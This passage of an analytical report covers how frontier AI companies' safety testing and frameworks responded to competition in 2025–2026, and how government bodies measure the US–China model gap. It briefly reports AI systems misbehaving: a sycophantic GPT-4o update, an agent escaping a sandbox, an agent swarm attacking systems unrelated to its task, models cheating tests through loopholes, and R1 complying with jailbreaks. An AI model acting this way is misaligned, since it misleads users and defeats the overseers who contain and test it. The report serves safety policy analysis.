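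Thibaut objected that so much attention to national security left little room to discuss the purpose of domestic regulation, and called some versions of the race argument "disingenuous". The Foundation for American Innovation made a better case against licensing model releases. It argued that licensing would probably fail because many developers would soon be able to build and give away models as good as those of 2024. This is a serious objection to licensing but not to testing, and the same post proposed that the US AI Safety Institute check open-weight models for security problems.

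### Weak safeguards as a reason for testing

R1 also gave advocates of more safety testing a concrete argument. In a *ChinaTalk* interview with Schneider (2025), Amodei discussed how readily DeepSeek produced information about biological weapons. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported in January that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests they tried. Meta's largest Llama model did almost as badly in the same comparison, so the problem was not limited to Chinese models. Ball thought that neither R1 nor o1 was yet capable enough for the most dangerous uses, so the weak safeguards mattered mainly as a warning about later models.

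In April the House committee published a report on DeepSeek. It recommended that agencies prepare for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI and that the Commerce Department monitor Chinese progress closely, according to ML Strategies (2025). These recommendations were among the more useful responses to R1, because a government that tracks its rivals is less likely to panic when they release a new model.

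In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to assess both American and foreign models. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published that autumn, found that when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, an updated R1 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. American developers still had no federal duty to let CAISI test their models.

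## Company safety testing and commitments under competition, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, American AI companies largely decided for themselves how long to test a model and what would make them hold it back. A rival's release could affect those decisions directly, by moving a launch date, or through the companies' safety frameworks. By 2026, the frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all tied some safeguards to what competitors did. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of some of these companies began asking for limits that would apply to everyone.

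### OpenAI's releases after DeepSeek R1

On January 27, 2025, the day of the sell-off, Sam Altman called R1 impressive in a post on X and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Chief executives rarely say publicly that a competitor's model has changed their schedule. But the launches that followed do not fit his statement very well.

| OpenAI release in 2025 | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
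| o3-mini | January 31 | Same day |
| Deep research | February 2 | February 25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27 | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16 | Same day |

Altman had said in December 2024 that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, and it did. He had expected the full o3 to follow shortly afterwards, but it took until April. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, is more likely to have launched early, but OpenAI had given no date for it, so outsiders cannot tell. R1's influence on features is easier to show. Altman credited R1 for OpenAI's decision to let users see more of its models' reasoning, a change the company made in early February.

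OpenAI published its safety report for deep research 23 days after the launch. The report said that OpenAI had completed its safety tests before giving the tool to its first customers. If so, the delay kept outsiders from checking the results but did not shorten the tests. OpenAI said it published no report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on March 25 and published its safety information three weeks later. Late reports hurt outside researchers, but they are weak evidence that a company tested less.

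### Shorter testing

Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported on April 11, 2025, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4 had up to six months two years earlier. One of them told Criddle that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Her sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

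OpenAI updated its safety framework four days after the Financial Times article. The Decoder noted the timing and described the new approach as automated tests backed by in-depth reviews. Automation is a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. If a model misbehaves in 1% of attempts, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of revealing it, while 500 attempts, which a computer can make in an afternoon, have more than a 99% chance. But testers must first know which behaviour to look for. The GPT-4 tester was describing abilities that people found by exploring, and adding computers speeds up exploration less. METR, which tested o3 before its release, said it did so in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

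The fall in testing time from six months to under a week is therefore good evidence that testers had less time to explore, but it doesn't measure how much less testing OpenAI did. The evidence that rivals caused the fall comes from anonymous insiders, who may know the reason but may also have heard only one side of an argument.

OpenAI's best-documented testing failure that spring had no known link to a competitor. On April 25 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that managers launched it because the formal tests and a trial with users looked good. More days of testing would have helped only if managers had given those doubts more weight. OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to block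 future launches.

### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. About two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, as Google's managers had done after ChatGPT's release. According to press accounts of the memo, OpenAI put off work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on Pulse, a personalised daily briefing, so that staff could focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better suited to each user. Most of the delayed projects would have brought in money or kept people using the product, and none was a safety project.

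OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11 and published a safety report the same day. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives refused some employees' request for more time to improve the model. The employees were reportedly worried about its quality, which may or may not have included safety. OpenAI said it had been working on the model for many months, so the code red could have affected only the last stage. The company also postponed a planned mode for adult content until it could estimate users' ages more accurately, which shows that it could still delay a product for safety reasons during the code red.

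OpenAI's memo reportedly called for "better use of user signals", meaning information on which answers people prefer. The company had said in May that the flattering version of GPT-4o came partly from a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rushing to give such signals more weight could make ChatGPT flatter users again. This is an inference from the memo, not a finding about GPT-5.2.

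Effects on safety spending and staff are even harder to establish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic devotes "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no percentage. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team in May 2024, eight months before R1, so R1 cannot explain that decision. To show that a rival's release reduced safety work, an outsider would need budgets or staff numbers from before and after the release, and evidence of why they changed. The companies do not regularly publish such figures. Resignations and reorganisations may reflect a cut, but researchers also leave for better offers, and companies sometimes move a dissolved team's work elsewhere.

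### Safeguards that depend on rivals

When OpenAI announced its revised Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

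Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the new clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether models could spread disinformation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now concentrates on three areas of severe harm, including biological and chemical weapons. It no longer covers persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had come closest to a "high" rating. Dropping the category saves testing time, but no public evidence ties the decision to a rival.

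Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 revision of the Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards benefit society only if all relevant developers use them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Anthropic changed its rules most. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will maintain regardless of its rivals from stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to on its own.

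The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets rules for two situations involving competitors. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its own models add relatively little to it, which the company calls a "marginal risk analysis", it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay the model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

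| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lets the company do less | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's own models add relatively little |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal councils | The chief executive and a designated safety officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument plays a major role |
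| What the company must disclose | That it has made an adjustment | Nothing specific to rivals | A comparison with competitors and its role in the decision, with some redactions allowed |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic therefore requires more people to agree than the other two companies do, and it promises to disclose more. But it publishes its regular risk reports every three to six months, so the public may learn of an argument about competitors after the company has acted on it. Anthropic does promise a separate analysis when it releases a model much more capable than those it has already assessed.

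#### The case for the clauses

Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It says that if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

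The argument is strong if the pause would be long and the rivals really are careless, but weaker for a delay of a few weeks, which would hardly end a company's research. Anthropic also gave up a firm promise because of what it expected competitors to do; it wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Kimi K3's weak safeguards later made the concern more concrete. Whether the model was dangerous enough to count as "high-risk" under OpenAI's rules is a separate question, which a developer could easily overlook in the first days after a release.

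#### The case against them

Every company can correctly argue that it adds little marginal risk, and the combined result can still be bad. Suppose five developers each add a 1% chance of a catastrophe. Each can correctly say that about four-fifths of the danger would remain if it stopped. If all five go ahead for that reason, the total risk is nearly 5%. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival prevents two developers with the same rule from undercutting each other. But a careless third company could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level, unless they take the condition about overall risk seriously.

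The companies also judge their rivals' progress themselves. This matters most for Anthropic's promise to delay, which applies only while the company has clear evidence that it leads. If the lead is in doubt, the promise no longer applies. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether it leads, but says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

A rival's impressive launch can make a company doubt that it still leads. If the company forgets that the rival chose its own tests, it could honestly conclude that it has lost its lead and end a delay it should have continued. OpenAI's clause is less exposed to this error because outsiders can test a released model's safeguards, though OpenAI could still misjudge how dangerous the model is.

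Waiting for independent tests would reduce the problem with little delay. With Kimi K3, a company that waited for the two governments' results before relaxing anything would have lost a week. None of the three frameworks explicitly requires such a wait, although OpenAI's promise to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed could include one.

Companies can also revise their own safety policies. Anthropic lists three revisions of its policy between early April and late May 2026, before the one in July. Its board approves changes after consulting the trust. Frequent revision makes promises about future behaviour harder to rely on, though it may simply reflect how fast the field moves. Laws now set a minimum for some of these documents. OpenAI intends its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, to meet the baseline requirements of California's AI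 law and the EU's code of practice, which apply to OpenAI even if a rival is careless.

### Calls to slow down together

If pausing alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, companies that worry about safety have a reason to seek a joint pause. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might achieve recursive self-improvement within two years, meaning that AI systems would design and train their own successors. It suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause development, which would require the leading developers to take part and prove that they had slowed. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

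Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. A commentary from China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. The timing shows that the company had a commercial interest in how people saw it, but not that the warning was false.

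Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September and gave two reasons for it. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He was reacting to what American companies had seen in their own models, not to a rival's release. He said that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to learn much from.

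His plan starts with giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He noted that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies soon backed the call.

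OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, on its own, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", though the size of that cost is OpenAI's own judgement. The pause is still evidence that companies don't always give in to race pressure, since OpenAI stopped even though it knew others might not.

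#### Chinese developers and the room to slow down

Chinese developers had not agreed to slow down, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 eight weeks before Amodei's essay. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Chinese developers are seven months behind American companies on average, according to Epoch AI. If American companies reached a dangerous level of capability a year later than planned and Chinese developers kept to their old pace, the Chinese developers would reach it about five months before the Americans.

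This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, because followers learn from the leaders' published methods and their models' outputs, so they might also slow down if the leaders did. But it explains why Amodei pairs a slowdown with export controls and talks with China. It also shows that an inflated report of a rival's progress can do harm without changing any company's tests. Someone who believed in July that America's lead had been "erased" would think that even a month's delay would put China ahead.

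In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress. He also admits a tension in Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to improve its habits, since "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a poor trade-off because even Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate, but he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

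#### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of progress. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. For each token of a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens, the measures are:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

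perplexity = e^loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's perplexity scores and accepted that they would give competitors a clearer view of its progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, and lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

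Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before crossing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. They argue that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind others. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also praise commercial competition and acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in building the most capable systems. Constantin notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or include a penalty for violations.

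Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit on loss alone would have serious gaps. Loss doesn't capture the improvements developers make through reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

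Kaplan also warned that developers could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They consider a perplexity limit worthwhile but weaker than other ways of slowing progress, and note that Pachocki had himself listed several weaknesses, including that scores are hard to compare between companies.

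Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

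In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow AI. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could cut the speed of progress by at most about half.

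A common limit on how well models can predict text would also restrict the leading companies first. Companies behind them could keep improving until they reached the limit, so the capability gap would shrink even if everyone complied. The safety benefit may justify this, but a company that agreed to the limit would need to tell whether a rival was catching up within the rules or breaking them. Published loss figures would help only if outsiders could check them.

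In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would do this kind of checking. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei says a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. Embedded evaluators could also see whether a company moved a launch date after a rival's release and which tests its staff then shortened. For GPT-4o and o3, the public learned about such decisions mainly from anonymous employees.

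## How the gap between American and Chinese models is measured, 2025–2026

On May 1, 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the leading American models. Four weeks later, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four months behind. The two organisations used different tests and compared different groups of models, so both figures can be correct. But a company considering whether it has time for a longer safety test might decide differently depending on which figure it read.

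### CAISI's method

CAISI (2026) explained its method alongside the results for V4 Pro. It works in five steps:

1. CAISI chooses its tests before it sees the results. For V4 Pro it reported nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
2. It includes some tests that the public cannot see, so that developers are unlikely to have trained on the questions. One is PortBench, which CAISI wrote itself and which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. Another is a restricted set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2.
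3. It runs the models with the same limits on tokens and the same software for using tools. It runs open-weight models on its own rented servers and reaches closed ones through their developers' services.
4. It fits an item response model, which uses all the results to estimate how able each AI model is and how difficult each task is.
5. It plots ability against release date and draws a straight line through the leading American models. The horizontal distance from a Chinese model to that line is the number of months it is behind.

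Psychologists developed item response models to compare students who had answered different exam questions. CAISI treats AI models as the students, which lets it combine results from older and newer benchmarks. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models for the V4 Pro estimate. The probability that a model solves a task is:

P(solve) = 1/(1 + 10^((d − θ)/400))

Here θ is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, both in points. If the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A picture caption in The Decoder wrongly described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which is impossible if the model already solves the task more than one time in ten.

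The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it cannot show that a model is good at mathematics but poor at hacking. CAISI deals with this partly by publishing the separate test results and, in later work, by fitting a second statistical model to the hacking tests alone.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI gave V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. On an easy task the figures might be 90% and 99%, a difference many users would not notice.

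Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds probably lies between 11 and 18.

On eight of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's results, the difference is much smaller than the 14-fold difference in odds given by the formula. The exception is a mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 solved every problem and V4 Pro solved 97%, so the ratio of their odds cannot be calculated. The largest of the other differences is in hacking, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and V4 Pro 32%, or about five times the odds. One reason for the smaller differences is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a third of its tasks have a difficulty of 200, a third 1,000 and a third 1,800. V4 Pro would solve 40% of them and GPT-5.5 would solve 62%, according to the formula. GPT-5.5 would then have 2.4 times the odds overall, even though it has 14 times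 the odds on every task. Whether this explains the whole discrepancy, or whether the formula fits some tests badly, can't be determined from the published averages.

CAISI converted points into months by finding the date when American models reached V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, and the trend line showed a gap of roughly the same length. If American models gained 460 points in those eight months, they gained about 58 a month, so V4 Pro's margin of error equals about half a month either way. That margin excludes the much larger uncertainty about which tests to use.

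DeepSeek's own results show how much that choice matters. They put V4 Pro level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. CAISI's table helps explain the six-month disagreement.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, restricted) | 63% | 46% |
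| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% |
| Three mathematics tests | 92–95% | 96–97% |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but was far behind on three other tests. Its developers could not easily have seen two of those three. Strong models all score above 90% on the mathematics tests, so these tests can hardly separate them any more.

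*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar pattern across many models, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind closed ones on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained on public questions, deliberately or by accident. They may also work hardest on the skills that well-known tests reward, which is legitimate but makes those tests a poor guide to other skills. Secrecy alone cannot explain V4 Pro's weak hacking score, since CAISI's hacking test is public.

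### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI has published four general evaluations of Chinese models.

| Model | Published | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of R1 | September 30, 2025 | The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in software and hacking |
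| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | About eight months behind |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older |

The 2025 evaluations compared test scores rather than giving a gap in months. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced the "over 20%" result in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That figure can be read as a relative difference or as a difference in percentage points. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8% (CAISI, 2025), which is 22% more tasks but only 12 percentage points. The difference could be far larger in hacking, where GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks in one test and V3.1 solved 40%.

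CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. The two scored the same on that hacking test, although Kimi did much better on another (50.5% against 36.7%). Kimi also beat every American model in the comparison on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about six months behind American models overall and about four months behind in hacking, where it matched Opus 4.6, a model from February. The overall gap appears to have narrowed from V4 Pro's eight months, but CAISI changed its tests between the two assessments. It stopped reporting ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a new hacking test. On the tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 scored seven percentage points higher in hacking and within three points of V4 Pro on everything else, including PortBench, where its 42% was slightly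 lower. GLM-5.2 was probably the better model, but some of the two-month improvement may come from the change in tests.

CAISI has also tested hacking ability separately. It assessed Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. Its September assessment found that a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, was the open-weight model most capable of hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

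These results can correct an exaggerated first impression only if they are published in time. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that government testers had examined DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. If this account is right, officials had an independent measurement of R1 at about the time Nvidia's shares lost 17% in a day. Publishing it might have calmed investors, or confirmed that R1 was close to OpenAI's o1.

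### Why other estimates differ

Other researchers' estimates range from a few months to more than half a year. Epoch AI found in May that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, the UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. Stanford University's annual AI Index gave the gap as a percentage instead of in months.

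| Estimate | Models compared | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2026 | Best American and best Chinese | Arena ratings by users | 2.7% |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro and American models | Five subjects, some tests private | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking | 4–7 months |
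| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | General index | 3 months |

#### Percentages

A percentage of a rating has no fixed meaning, so the 2.7% gap may not be as small as it sounds next to eight months. Arena calculates ratings from users' blind choices between answers, on a scale where a 400-point difference again means ten times the odds. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, which means users prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Users may not be able to tell which of two good answers is correct, so models with similar ratings can still differ greatly on hard tasks.

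The zero point of such a scale is also arbitrary. V4 Pro's score is 37% below GPT-5.5's, but adding 1,000 points to every ability and difficulty would reduce that gap to 20% without changing any of CAISI's predictions. In Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158 and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference of only 5%, although the two models came out more than eight months apart. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, reported in October that the gap had fallen to "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. A gap that small could still correspond to a lag of several months.

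#### Groups of models

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. The two comparisons often give similar results because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but they can differ because American companies also publish open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in 2024. That release shortened the open-weight gap, but because Meta is American, the 71-day figure doesn't measure how far behind China was. The difference between the two comparisons may partly explain why Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, while a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open-weight models about three months behind in October 2025.

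Raschka's figures also suggest that the size of a gap does not determine how strongly people react to it. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, almost twice as far as Llama 3.1, but only R1 caused a historic fall in share prices. *How far behind are open models?*, however, finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

#### Subjects and tasks

UK AISI tested models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, attempted five times each, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, attempted ten times. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the long attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall either when it cannot hack a machine or when it loses track of a long plan.

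A four-month gap can also hide a large jump in ability. UK AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21, GPT-5.5 at 41 and Mythos Preview at 57. GLM-5.2 had matched the best models of February, but this did not mean that a match for April's best models would follow two months later. UK AISI gives the same caution about its own estimate.

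#### Dates and rules for counting

Raschka looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight one. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on October 23, released the weights on November 4, and still had the best open-weight model on December 3. The gap was 52, 64 or 93 days, depending on which of these three dates is the endpoint. The usual definition of "months behind" counts up to the follower's release, which gives about two months rather than three.

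Counting back to the first American model that matched a Chinese model's score can also make small differences look large. In Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. A Chinese model that scored 150 in late April 2026 would be more than eight months behind, while one that scored 153.4 might be only five months behind, even though the margins of error for individual models are wider than this 3.4-point difference. CAISI's straight line is less sensitive to jumps between models, but it assumes steady American progress and will give misleading results when progress speeds up.

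Two indexes from the same firm can give different results. Raschka used a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, on which Fable 5.1 had already reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's level. On the day Kimi came out, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the firm's regular index, while Fable 5.1 scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Someone who used the regular index that day could fairly report that a Chinese model ranked second in the world.

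### Criticisms of CAISI's evaluations

#### Secret tests

Outsiders cannot check whether PortBench is a fair test of programming, because CAISI has not released its tasks. Releasing them would defeat the purpose of the test by letting developers train on them. CAISI promised a detailed description instead. It also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which V4 Pro did badly. Outsiders cannot verify this, and the commitment covers only one evaluation at a time, so CAISI can change the set before the next one, as it did for GLM-5.2.

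The measured gap also depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally for V4 Pro, so abstract reasoning, with one test in the published results, counted as much as mathematics, with three. Someone who thinks abstract puzzles have little to do with useful work would give them less weight and find a smaller gap.

A model can also do badly because the tester set it up badly. To rule this out, CAISI reproduced the developers' own scores on some public tests. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt that Z.ai supplied; scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also recommends reading transcripts of test runs to catch models that cheat, for example by exploiting a loophole in a task. These precautions are sensible, but a developer's specialists may still get better results from their own model. UK AISI admits that its tests probably underestimate open-weight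 models slightly for this reason.

#### A competitor's government

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the first DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its official duties include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In an August 2026 letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) pointed out that one head of the center had been forced out after four days and the next had resigned after three months. He also complained that the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

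None of this proves that the scores are biased. CAISI has published findings unfavorable to American companies, including V4 Pro's low cost. It also reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could trick GLM-5.2 into following an attacker's instructions. More importantly, UK AISI used its own short hacking tasks and also found GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6. Britain is an American ally, but its institute has less reason to exaggerate an American lead. No comparable outside check exists for PortBench, so CAISI's overall estimates deserve somewhat less confidence than its estimates for hacking.

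It is also unclear which way a biased American agency would lean, because a large gap supports the claim that American policy is working, while a small one supports requests for money or stricter export controls.

#### Costs

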